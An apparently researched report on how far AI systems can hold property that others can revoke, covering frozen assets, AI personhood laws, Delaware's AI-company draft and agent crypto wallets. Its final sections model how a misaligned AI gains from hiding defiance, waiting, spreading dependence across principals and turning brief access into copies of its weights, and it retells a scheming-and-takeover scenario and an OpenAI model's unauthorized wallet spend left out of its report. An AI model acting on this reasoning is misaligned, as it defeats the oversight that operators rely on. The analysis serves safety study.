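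It also seems to have affected what Europe did with the Russian reserves. The European Central Bank warned that confiscating them could make other countries reluctant to hold euros. Governments have used the proceeds to support Ukraine but left the principal at Euroclear. Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) reports that an EU court dismissed Hungary's challenge to that aid. Euroclear has its own reason to resist a transfer. Its chief executive warned in November 2026 that moving about €185 billion of the assets to another body could bankrupt it, since they make up more than 80% of its balance sheet, according to Moskva 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). Russia has kept its title to the money because other people had an interest in leaving it in place, but it still cannot use the money.

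The protection can also disappear when other owners are confident they won't be next. In 1938 the German government forced Jewish owners to sell or give up their businesses. Other Germans' property stayed fairly secure, and many of them bought Jewish property cheaply. So owners don't reliably defend every owner, least of all one whom the public regards as an enemy. An AI system caught attacking people would be in that position from the start.

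If a company cancels its own agent's password, no other company has reason to worry about its property. But if a government tried to seize every server that runs AI agents, the people and companies that own those servers would object, and they could vote, lobby and sue. Group defense by owners therefore gives AI systems some indirect protection against the state, but almost none against the operator. AI systems might also try to defend one another, as Karnofsky supposes, but they would have to disobey their principals to do it.

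### Whether the loser can carry on

Rouleau thought that freezing the protesters' accounts had probably shrunk the protest somewhat, but police still had to arrest 196 people and take away 115 vehicles to clear the protesters from Ottawa. Russia fought on for years after losing the use of nearly half its reserves. The central bank's governor told parliament in November that Russia's private investors had found ways around the freezes and recovered most of their own frozen assets, partly through substitute bonds, which Russian borrowers issue at home to replace bonds held abroad.

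A person who has lost all their property can still argue, hide, borrow from relatives or pick up a weapon. An AI system can do none of this once its operator takes away its chips, because it stops running. People need food and shelter from others, but they can think without using anyone else's hardware. To stop a person from acting, a state has to imprison or kill them, which takes physical force and usually a trial. Stopping a model may take one command, and an order has already taken two Anthropic models offline.

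This is the best of the three replies. For computing power, it shows a difference in kind that doesn't depend on how courts behave or whom other owners choose to defend. But it applies to fewer cases than people tend to assume. An agent that loses a bank account but keeps its chips is in roughly the protesters' position, because it has less money but can plan as well as before. When one operator stops a model, other operators' copies keep running. And anyone who has a stopped model's weights can start it again, so stopping a model is not equivalent to killing a person.

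Money and accounts are thus roughly as secure for an AI system as they are for a human, but computing power that people can withdraw everywhere at once is less secure than human property. This partly supports the argument from revocability, because an AI system can't use anything else it might hold while it isn't running.

### What Roman slaves did with revocable property

Under Roman law, a slave could own nothing, but a master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for the slave to manage. Capable people thus held a lot of property only as long as their masters allowed it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that some legal scholars have used the *peculium* as a model for AI systems, and warns that comparing machines with oppressed people risks trivializing what human rights achieved. This report uses the comparison only to examine what someone can do with assets that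 another person can reclaim.

Slaves could run shops, lend money and manage other slaves who were part of the fund. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius, was a paymaster at a treasury in Gaul. When he died on a visit to Rome, sixteen of his own slaves, including a doctor and two cooks, put up a monument to him, though in law they all belonged to Tiberius.

A master could take the fund back at any time, and the main legal restraint came from the slave's creditors. Someone who had traded with the slave could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, and a master who emptied it to cheat creditors was still liable for what he had removed. This protected people who did business with the slave and made them more willing to do so. The slave had no claim against the master. An AI agent could similarly benefit from having customers and suppliers who would lose money if its operator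 closed its accounts.

The arrangement worked as long as the slave used the fund in ways the master would tolerate. The fund was a poor basis for a revolt because the master could reclaim it at the first sign of trouble. The most famous Roman slave revolt started with almost no property. Plutarch writes that Spartacus and seventy-seven other gladiators broke out of their school in 73 BC with cleavers and spits from a kitchen, then found wagons full of weapons. They and the thousands who joined them fought Roman armies for about two years, which was possible because, as people, they could keep acting after their masters withdrew support.

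Many slaves used the fund to buy their freedom, with the master's agreement. The master could take back the money until the slave spent it, but ordinarily couldn't take back the freedom it bought. An AI system could do something similar without anyone's agreement by using a company's account, which the company could close the next day, to copy its weights to machines the company didn't control.

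## Whether an AI system could own things in law

No AI system can own anything in law today, because only persons can. The law recognizes two kinds of person: human beings, and entities such as companies that it treats as persons for practical purposes. AI systems are neither. A Roman slave could become an owner by buying his freedom, but AI systems currently have no equivalent way to become owners. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff, but Luna can't own anything in the shop.

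So premise 1 of the argument from revocability is true of legal title, because a person or a company owns whatever an AI system uses. But people made this rule and could change it, and some are trying to, either to let AI systems own things or to rule that out more firmly.

### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four of the bills had become law by September 2026.

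| State | What the measure does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Law since 2026 |
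| Oklahoma | Would declare that AI systems aren't persons and can't hold legal rights | Passed the House in March 2026, stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri, Ohio, Wisconsin | Would also bar AI from owning property and holding corporate office | Not law as of September 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Would deny AI personhood, with definitions copied from Utah | Not law as of September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI isn't a person | A legislator announced it in September 2026 |

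The votes have been lopsided. Tennessee's bill passed 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House voted 94–2, though HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill then stalled in the Senate with many others. Kentucky's proposal would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Many sponsors worry about people using AI to avoid liability. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* would stop companies from hiding behind layers of corporate entities when their AI systems cause harm.

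The four laws changed little at first, because AI systems already had no rights. As AI Frontiers explains, the laws mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds.

A company is a legal person and can own property, but none of the four laws addresses whether its managers must also be persons. The Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills would partly close this gap by keeping AI out of corporate office.

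### Companies with nobody in them

The law professor Shawn Bayern found the best-known way through that gap. It uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and whose internal rules are in an operating agreement. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, sets out the steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to take whatever actions a particular piece of software specifies.
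3. The person withdraws, which leaves a company that has property, no members, and software deciding what to do with it.

Other kinds of business are less suitable. In Delaware and across the country, a corporation needs a board of human directors. Two people could form a partnership, bind it to follow the software, and then leave, but the partnership probably wouldn't survive their departure because a partnership has historically meant an association of two or more people.

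LLCs have a rule against this as well. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for states to adopt, a company dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern's argument depends on this rule being absent from the Act's list of dissolution rules that an operating agreement can't change. The founder could therefore apparently write an agreement that overrides the rule.

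A court might well resist this reading. The 90 days plausibly exist to give heirs time to settle the company's affairs after a sole member dies, and a judge needn't treat a gap in a list as permission for ownerless companies. Fagan thinks current law probably prohibits entities without human managers, and adds that courts could still hold the founder responsible, for instance by disregarding the company's separate existence. Government Technology reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, also doubts that AI could start an LLC, because of the "human touches" involved. But The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* cites a 2023 paper in Science that found no clear legal bar to AI-run companies in several states.

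If Bayern's device worked, it would be the closest thing in current law to an AI system owning property. The company would have no owner who could take the assets back. In Hohfeld's terms, it would have an immunity against its founder, but not against its creditors, the courts or the legislature.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware is considering a kind of company designed to be managed by AI, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai and co-wrote the Science paper, made the case for it in Fortune (2026). They argue that a legal identity lets the law recognize an autonomous system and gives claimants an entity from which to seek damages. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of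 the US House Oversight Committee, had already written to Delaware's governor to request documents about the proposal.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would let an AIC own property and sue in its own name, with an AI agent as its manager. But the AIC would need to have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware business. It would dissolve if it had none, regardless of its operating agreement, which would close Bayern's loophole.

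The member also keeps a great deal of control. It can dissolve the company at any time and change the agent's abilities and training. Only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, so an AI manager couldn't sue on its own to protect the assets. To join the test program, the member has to swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent.

The state could act even faster than the courts that freeze human assets. An official who had reasonable grounds to believe that an AIC's member was about to break the law or harm the state's interests could order the AIC dissolved immediately. The member could appeal only to the committee that runs the program. The legislature could repeal the whole scheme at any time.

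Getting the money out would take longer. The member can't withdraw funds if that would leave the company short of capital, and creditors must be paid first when the company closes. If the company notifies known claimants, it must give them at least 120 days to respond. By comparison, the user of the booking-site agent could simply close the agent's hosting account.

An owner with many such companies could make the process even slower. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split one business among many thinly funded entities. Zucca worries that victims would go unpaid, but anyone trying to recover the assets would also have to find and close every company.

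### Trusts, guardians and full personhood

In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and has to use it for a beneficiary or a purpose. US law already allows trusts for the care of pets, which can't own anything either, and a legislature could allow something similar for an AI system. If the person who set up the trust made it irrevocable, they couldn't take the property back. But a trustee would still control the property, and a court could replace the trustee.

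Guardianship would let an AI system hold title itself while people acted for it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognise it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses the river to argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society puts together for its own reasons. On this account, a society could make an AI system liable to punishment without giving it a vote, and could decide that someone should be able to sue it without first settling whether it is conscious.

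Leibo and colleagues' other example is a ship. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software. Personhood of this kind would make an AI system's assets easier to take, because the court would have a defendant.

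Full personhood wouldn't necessarily free an AI system from its owner. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, as saying that legal persons can own other legal persons. Shareholders own companies, for example. To put its assets beyond its developer's reach, an AI system would need a right not to be owned as well as a right to own property.

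### Orphan AI

An AI system could also end up with money and no owner by accident. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects stories from the internet, emails them to paying subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter keeps running and collecting subscription fees.

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without human instruction. He thinks this would be bad because people could give up ownership of their AI systems and keep using the services tax-free. Fagan responds by using old rules of property law to find an owner.

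If someone can trace the system to its creator, the creator owns it by accession, the rule that a cow's owner also owns its calf. This covers systems that the original system creates, even a century later, provided the creator still exists. The creator would also own the systems' earnings.

If nobody can trace the software, its ownership depends on where it runs. If it runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, that user owns it, again by accession. If it runs on a large cloud provider's machines, Fagan would apply first possession, under which an ownerless thing belongs to whoever takes it first. In this case, that is the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If the system isn't worth capturing, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

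A developer who had lost track of a system could therefore recover it in two ways: by proving a connection to it, perhaps from old payment records or the code itself, or by gaining access before anyone else, which would be much easier if the developer had kept a key. A developer who had hidden the connection to avoid tax would have trouble proving it.

The AI system never becomes the owner under these rules. Its legal position is worse than that of an agent with an owner, because a stranger who captures it may keep it. In practice the encryption could still protect it well, since the right to keep it doesn't help anyone break the encryption. This matters most for cryptocurrency, which people hold with a key rather than by legal title.

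### Property as a reason to cooperate

Some scholars want AI systems to have property because it would give them something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a case in which a user accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's home because the user's network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no one can tell which of them was responsible.

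Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate. The owner would first give one to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A court could trace any certified action to a human owner.

The A-corp is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. Whatever their goals, they need money, energy and above all computing power, which the A-corp would own. A manager that let an unreliable agent use the certificate could lose these resources, so it would have a reason to check agents before trusting them. Badly run A-corps would go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to obey the law to avoid paying damages.

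Salib and Goldstein make a broader case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They say that humans and a capable AI system with different goals face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be safer if it disabled the other first, although both would do better at peace. They argue that rights to hold property and make contracts would let the two sides trade repeatedly, giving each future gains to protect.

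The rights have to be secure because trade is worth much less to an AI system if people are likely to end it. Suppose each round of trade is worth *g* to the system, and after each round people let the trade continue with probability *p*. The expected value of trading is *g* + *pg* + *p*²*g* and so on, which adds up to *g*/(1 − *p*). That is 2*g* if *p* is 0.5 and 100*g* if *p* is 0.99. A system that valued attacking at 50*g*, after allowing for the chance of failure, would do better to attack in the first case and to trade in the second.

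### Whether rights would make power harder to take back

One objection is that property also makes an attack more likely to succeed. A system that has traded profitably for ten years can afford more computing power, lawyers and human help than it could at first, so the 50*g* doesn't stay at 50*g*. AI Frontiers accepts that a rogue AI system might use property, contracts and companies to build up wealth or political power, but notes that a sufficiently powerful one might do this without legal status.

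In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that giving AI almost any rights, including by allowing corporations run only by machines, would start a slide toward human disempowerment. They want the law to require human control over AI systems.

Both sides assume that rights would make an AI system's assets harder to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein want this because a promise that people can break whenever they like gives an AI system little reason to cooperate. A compromise would be to let courts take the system's property only as a penalty for wrongdoing, as when an A-corp has to pay damages. That might work well on a system that expects to be in business for decades, but it would do little to deter one that expects to be out of the courts' reach by next month. The argument from revocability is about the second kind of system.

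Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose almost the opposite design. They would register AI agents as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person, and have software check an agent's actions against its legal permissions as it acts. A "legal kill switch" would end the agent's authority. Since all of that authority comes through a legal person, an agent cut off from that person should lose all of it, whereas an ordinary API token can outlast the company whose agent uses it. The weakness is that a seller who doesn't check the register can still do business with an unregistered agent, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits.

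Legal title would make an AI system's assets slower to revoke, but they could still be revoked. Banks have frozen the accounts of human owners within days, and those owners had better legal protection than anyone has proposed for AI. Title would change who can revoke the assets and what they have to show first. An operator can now cancel an agent's key in seconds without giving a reason. If the agent had title, the operator might need a court order, and the agent would keep its access for however long it took to get one.

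The delay would be most dangerous if an AI-run company owned the chips that its AI manager ran on. The company would then be the operator, and its manager would have no reason to switch itself off. People could still cut the power or go to court, but the manager would control the fastest off switch unless the human owner had kept one, as the Delaware General Assembly's draft would require.

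## Cryptocurrency held by AI agents

No AI system can legally own money, but cryptocurrency doesn't depend on the law to settle who can spend it. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin or ether consists of entries in a blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of independent computers. The ledger records how much each address holds, and every address has a matching private key, a long secret number. To spend the money, someone signs a message with the key that sends the money to another address. The computers check the signature before updating the ledger, but they don't check who signed, so an AI agent that knows the key can spend as easily as a person can. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient in a correctly signed message on the blockchain.

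People have self-custody when they hold the key to their cryptocurrency themselves, with no bank or exchange in between. A bank can freeze an account because the money moves only when the bank changes its records. With self-custody, no company can do this, and only the recipient can return a payment. In practice the holder has something close to Hohfeld's immunity against banks, courts and whoever set up the wallet, but not against anyone else who learns the key or against the network's users acting together. When The DAO, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money), went wrong in 2016, stopping it took a disputed split of the whole Ethereum network, as Hu and Fangting (2026) recount in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*.

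Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's secret can spend from it, as an internal OpenAI model did on 26 June 2026. The model was putting smart contracts on a test network, where developers practice with coins that aren't real money. Faridi (2026), in *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet*, reports that its instructions didn't provide a funded account. The model used a public seed phrase, a list of words that can regenerate a key, to spend from a wallet that wasn't its own. It then left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. Nobody can cancel a seed phrase the way a company can cancel a stolen password, so the most an owner can do is move the coins to a new address before someone else does.

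### Four ways to give an agent a wallet

An agent with a wallet doesn't necessarily control the money in it. A company may run the wallet, the owner may set limits on it, the agent may share the key with a person, or secure hardware may seal the key so that no person can read it. The table lists sharing in two rows because knowing the whole key is very different from holding part of it.

| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can stop the agent's spending |
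|---|---|---|
| A company runs the wallet | The company, when the agent asks | The company, its customer, a court |
| The owner sets limits | The agent within the limits, and the owner | The owner |
| The agent and a person both know the whole key | Either of them alone | Nobody, though the person can move the money first |
| The agent and a person each hold part of the key | Only both together | The person |
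| Secure hardware seals the key | The program inside the hardware | Whoever can switch off the machine |

A company-run wallet is much like a bank account. The agent has a login, but the company holds the key and can therefore freeze the money as quickly as the Canadian banks did.

A wallet with limits applies least privilege to money. Under a draft Ethereum standard, the owner sets a maximum for each payment, a list of permitted actions and an expiry date, and can revoke the agent's permission at any time. The wallet is a smart contract that rejects any payment outside the limits, so the agent can't get around them by persuading somebody. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends controls like these on the grounds that an ordinary key, which gives its holder unilateral control, is a poor fit for autonomous agents.

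*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a common way to divide a key between the user's devices, a service and a recovery channel, so that several parts are needed to sign a payment. How well this restrains an agent depends on who holds the parts. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* proposes dividing a key among several servers that all run the same agent. That protects the owner if someone hacks one server, but not if the agent misbehaves, since every server would probably approve the same bad payment. A person has far more control if the agent can only propose payments. Yellow's *Can You Trust an AI With Your Crypto?* describes a system from the payments company MoonPay and the device maker Ledger in which someone must physically confirm each trade.

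The sealed key relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The chip can generate a key and never release it. People can still control how the agent uses the key, because the chip runs whatever program somebody put inside it. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes agent wallets in which the chip signs a payment only if it meets preset limits. But someone can also program the same hardware so that no person, including themselves, can control the wallet.

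### TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE, which researchers from Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots built in 2024, was the first clear case of an agent whose key no person could read. Its X account began posting on 30 October by sharing its Ethereum wallet address, according to Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024).

The team wanted to prove that nobody was secretly writing the agent's posts or spending its money. The creators of other popular bots couldn't prove this because they also had the passwords and keys, and nobody could check a promise to forget them. So the team had software inside a secure chip take over an email account and the X account, replace the passwords with ones that no person had seen, and close off the usual ways of recovering them. The chip also generated the Ethereum key, then issued a signed certificate identifying the program it was running, which outsiders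 could compare with the published code.

TEE_HEE thus had exclusive control of two online accounts and one key. The experiment was about control, and the agent wasn't rich. Outsiders launched a token named after it, and the token's total value approached $50 million within six hours. The team disowned the token, and that total was not the amount in TEE_HEE's wallet.

People could still stop the agent in several ways. It ran on a single machine, which the team could turn off. After seven days, the program revealed the account passwords to the team so that they could recover the accounts. Nous Research describes no such release for the Ethereum key. The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the chip, and TEE_HEE reached it through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models and could have refused the requests. X could also have suspended the account.

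Nous Research writes that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend", which is nearly the opposite of Bentham's view that property exists because the law defends it. By Nous's standard, TEE_HEE's only property was its secrets. Shutting it down would have stopped it from spending its ether but wouldn't have given the ether to anyone else. Ending someone's use of an asset usually goes along with recovering it, but when the asset is controlled by a sealed key, people may be able to end its use without recovering it.

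### What later agents have held

The most famous wealthy AI agent is Truth Terminal, a bot that the researcher and performance artist Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its posts inspired a token called GOAT, which it promoted after receiving some. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) puts the resulting holding at over $1 million, and *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) says that the bot made millions over the following year.

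Truth Terminal is good evidence that an AI system can attract money, but poor evidence that an AI system can control money. Nous Research used it as its example of a bot whose creator also holds the key, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* says that Ayrey gave the bot limited autonomy to post.

The agents on Spore.fun, which launched on 25 December 2024, have a better claim to holding their own cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the experiment for several months and interviewed its developers. Each agent kept its keys in secure hardware, issued a token, and paid for its own computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring, and one that didn't reach that value in time had to delete itself. The experiment produced five generations, but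 by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072.45 in its wallet.

Although nobody could read the agents' keys, the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. They also rewrote the agents' program after automated traders wiped out the first generation by buying new tokens the moment they appeared. X could have cut the agents off from the audience that bought their tokens.

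A blockchain shows only that someone used the right key, so it can't establish who controls an agent's money. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform to show that the usual assumption that each key has one controller is unsafe. An address said to belong to "an AI" may therefore be controlled by a person, a group or a program, and only evidence about the hardware and software can show which.

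In 2026, companies made wallets for agents an ordinary product. Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in February, and EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reports that the Base network let agents receive, transfer and spend funds in November. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that x402, a standard that lets software pay for each request it makes to a website, handled hundreds of thousands of payments, each worth almost nothing. These agents resemble the booking-site agent with its monthly limit more than they resemble TEE_HEE.

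### Which harms are new

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes AI agents dangerous in ways that bank money doesn't. They imagine an agent that someone has told to increase its holdings, and that does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They then describe three new sources of harm:

- Autonomy: no bank can freeze the proceeds, and nobody can delete the contract.
- Anonymity: addresses don't carry names, so investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent and shut it down.
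- Automaticity: a smart contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions, so suppliers and accomplices don't have to trust the agent.

They concede much of the case against their view. Exchanges can identify customers and refuse transactions, investigators can follow payments on a public ledger, and programmers can build an emergency exit into a contract. They also grant that AI systems may turn out to be easier to make safe than they fear.

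Allen and colleagues, in a survey Juels later co-edited, reject the marketing claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish the ability to decide for oneself from resistance to being shut down, and point out that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for human approval, but ordinary payment systems can do that too, as Stripe's do for the booking-site agent. They also warn separately of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that could run where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene.

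The survey's reply works well against the first two harms. An agent whose operator can stop it isn't autonomous in the relevant sense, even if its money is safe. Anonymity is only partly new, since an agent with a human ally could already conceal its identity by acting under the ally's name.

The reply works less well against automaticity. An agent that has lost its server can't pay a bribe from a bank account, but a contract it funded earlier can still pay whoever meets the conditions. But a contract can't observe events outside its blockchain. If payment depends on such an event, the contract has to rely on an oracle, a service that supplies outside information to the blockchain, and the people who run the oracle might refuse.

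### What people can still withdraw

Much of the cryptocurrency that agents use has an issuer. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Allen and colleagues say that payments through x402 and similar systems overwhelmingly use stablecoins. The two best-known issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens at any address and do so when governments request it under sanctions. An agent whose tokens were frozen would still have its key but couldn't move them. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them.

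Exchanges are another point of control. Since 2013, US guidance has treated businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. An exchange therefore often has a legal reason to ask who a customer is, and it can refuse to turn an agent's ether into dollars. Marino and Juels reply that some exchanges check customers poorly and that stablecoins increasingly make conversion into dollars unnecessary. Both points are true, but the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze an agent's coins. The agent could limit that risk by keeping most of its savings in ether and converting only what it was about to spend.

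Whoever houses the secure hardware can disconnect it and may be able to extract the key. Researchers have published several attacks on such chips, including one demonstrated on a machine running Flashbots software. Flashbots responded that this was a lab machine and that its production systems work under different security assumptions. A successful attack would let people recover the money as well as stop the agent from spending it.

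The agent also needs a server. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect agents to cover their own costs in the near future, but acknowledge that shutting down such an agent's only host disables it whatever its balance. Hu and Fangting write that an agent running on a blockchain can't die and "can only go bankrupt", since anyone could revive it decades later by putting money in its wallet, but this is true only while somebody provides machines for it to run on.

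### What a million dollars would buy

Suppose an agent holds $1 million in ether with a sealed key. Nobody can reclaim the money, and the agent's operator hasn't yet noticed anything wrong. Some sellers use software that accepts payment from anyone, so nobody needs to approve the agent's purchase.

| Purchase | Who could refuse it or end it | What is left if the operator stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
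| Other cryptocurrencies, bought through a smart contract | Nobody, except the issuer of a stablecoin | Coins that nobody can spend |
| Use of an AI model that accepts cryptocurrency | The company selling access | Nothing |
| Rented servers running copies of the agent | The hosting company | The copies, until someone stops them |
| Small jobs for people, through an online marketplace | The workers and the marketplace | The finished work |
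| A smart contract that offers a reward | Usually nobody; an oracle's operators if it needs one | The offer and the money behind it |

Workers are the exception, because a worker has to accept each job. But the worker doesn't need to know that an AI system is paying, or what the job is for.

Computing would be cheap. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about one dollar an hour for an agent using a model from the company MiniMax. At that rate, $1 million would run one copy continuously for about 114 years, or 114 copies for one year. A more capable model would cost more. This is a very small force compared with the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's scenario, but 114 copies working without a break could still do a lot of damage.

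The agent might also earn enough to replace what it spends. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue at least covers its total costs. They cite an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would just cover the $168 needed to run an agent for a week at a dollar an hour. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which the best agent they mention succeeded on only 2.5%. But they point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow kind of work, and they expect more kinds to become profitable as models grow more efficient and computing gets cheaper.

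Copies of itself would be the agent's most useful purchase, because they could survive the loss of the original server. Qu and colleagues say that a family of copies persists if it creates new copies faster than people shut them down. If each copy starts another every ten days on average, the family shrinks if people find and stop each copy after eight days, and grows if they take twelve. Money lets the agent start copies faster, but it doesn't make them harder to find. The copies also need a model, and unless it is open-weight, its developer can cut them all off at once.

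An agent with a million dollars still couldn't buy a building in its own name, or much else from sellers who check identities, since they would want a person or a company. In tests that Allen and colleagues cite, models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had particular trouble with identity checks. Newer models may do better, and Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that hires people to pass the checks for it. But Lee argued that an AI system couldn't secretly build an army even with a trillion dollars, a million times as much.

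The operator can't touch the million, but can still stop the agent at any time. The money is then useless to the agent unless it has already paid for somewhere else to run, or for something that works without it. An agent that expected its operator to find out would therefore have no more time to spend the money than an agent with an ordinary company account.

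## What an asset is worth when others can withdraw it

The agent with a million dollars in ether could spend it only until the operator stopped the agent. The value of anything that someone else can withdraw is likewise limited by how long the holder can use it. A simple model with hypothetical rates illustrates how large this effect could be.

Suppose an asset yields an amount *u* per day, in money, computing time or anything else, and people withdraw it with probability *λ* at the end of each day. The chance of keeping it after each day is 1 − *λ*, so the expected total is *u*/*λ*, by the same sum that gave the value of repeated trade with people.

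Suppose *λ*, the daily rate at which access is withdrawn, is 0.001 while the system behaves as its principals want and 0.5 once they have seen it defy them. A compliant system can then expect about 1,000 days of use, and an openly defiant one about 2. A server that earns $10 a day is therefore worth about $10,000 to the compliant system and $20 to the defiant one.

If AI systems could only rebel openly, the argument from revocability would be right that a rich starting position is worth little to a rebel. But *λ* goes up when people notice the defiance, which may be long after it starts. Suppose a system misuses the asset secretly, with a 1% chance each day that its principals find out:

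| Conduct | Expected days of use | Chance of still having the asset on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| As the principals want | 1,000 | 97% |
| Secretly defiant | 93 | 74% |
| Openly defiant | 2 | Almost none |

The secretly defiant system gets 46 times as much out of the asset as the openly defiant one.

### Concealment and waiting

A revocable asset gives an AI system an incentive to behave well, but also to hide any misconduct. If the secretly defiant system halved its daily chance of discovery, it would keep the asset for about 168 days instead of 93.

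A system can also gain by waiting. If it behaves well for 100 days, it has a 90% chance of still holding the asset at the end. If an attack today has a 20% chance of success, waiting is better as long as an attack after the delay, with the asset still held, has more than about a 22% chance. The system might use the time to gain more permissions or to learn how its principals monitor it.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tells a story about such a system. In March 2028 an AI company uses a model called CoCo-Q, which is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the company's. CoCo-Q would like to seize power. It finds several security holes in its data center, but none offers a good enough chance to justify the risk of getting caught. So it mostly does its job, and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it. The company never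 learns that anything is wrong. That December it deploys a more capable misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over.

CoCo-Q waits, and its successor, CoCo-R, takes over instead. This limits what a model can gain by waiting, since a company will probably replace an early model before it is strong enough to act. The early model then gains only if its successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it, and Redwood Research doubts that it could count on either.

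A system can also protect itself by getting its assets from several principals. A principal who grants all three of a system's assets can take them all back at once. If three principals grant one each and act independently, the chance that an openly defiant system loses everything on the first day falls from 1/2 to 1/8, though the expected total yield stays the same. This helps only if the assets can substitute for one another, because a system that needs all three is worse off when any of three principals can stop it. It also helps less if the principals warn each other.

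The formula doesn't cover assets that the system has already turned into something lasting, such as copies of its weights on outside machines. Roman slaves did this when they used a revocable fund to buy their freedom. If the conversion takes three days of use, an openly defiant system has a 25% chance of finishing it and a secretly defiant one about 99%. Two days of access can therefore be very valuable to a system that can convert it into something lasting.

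### When seeking power is rational

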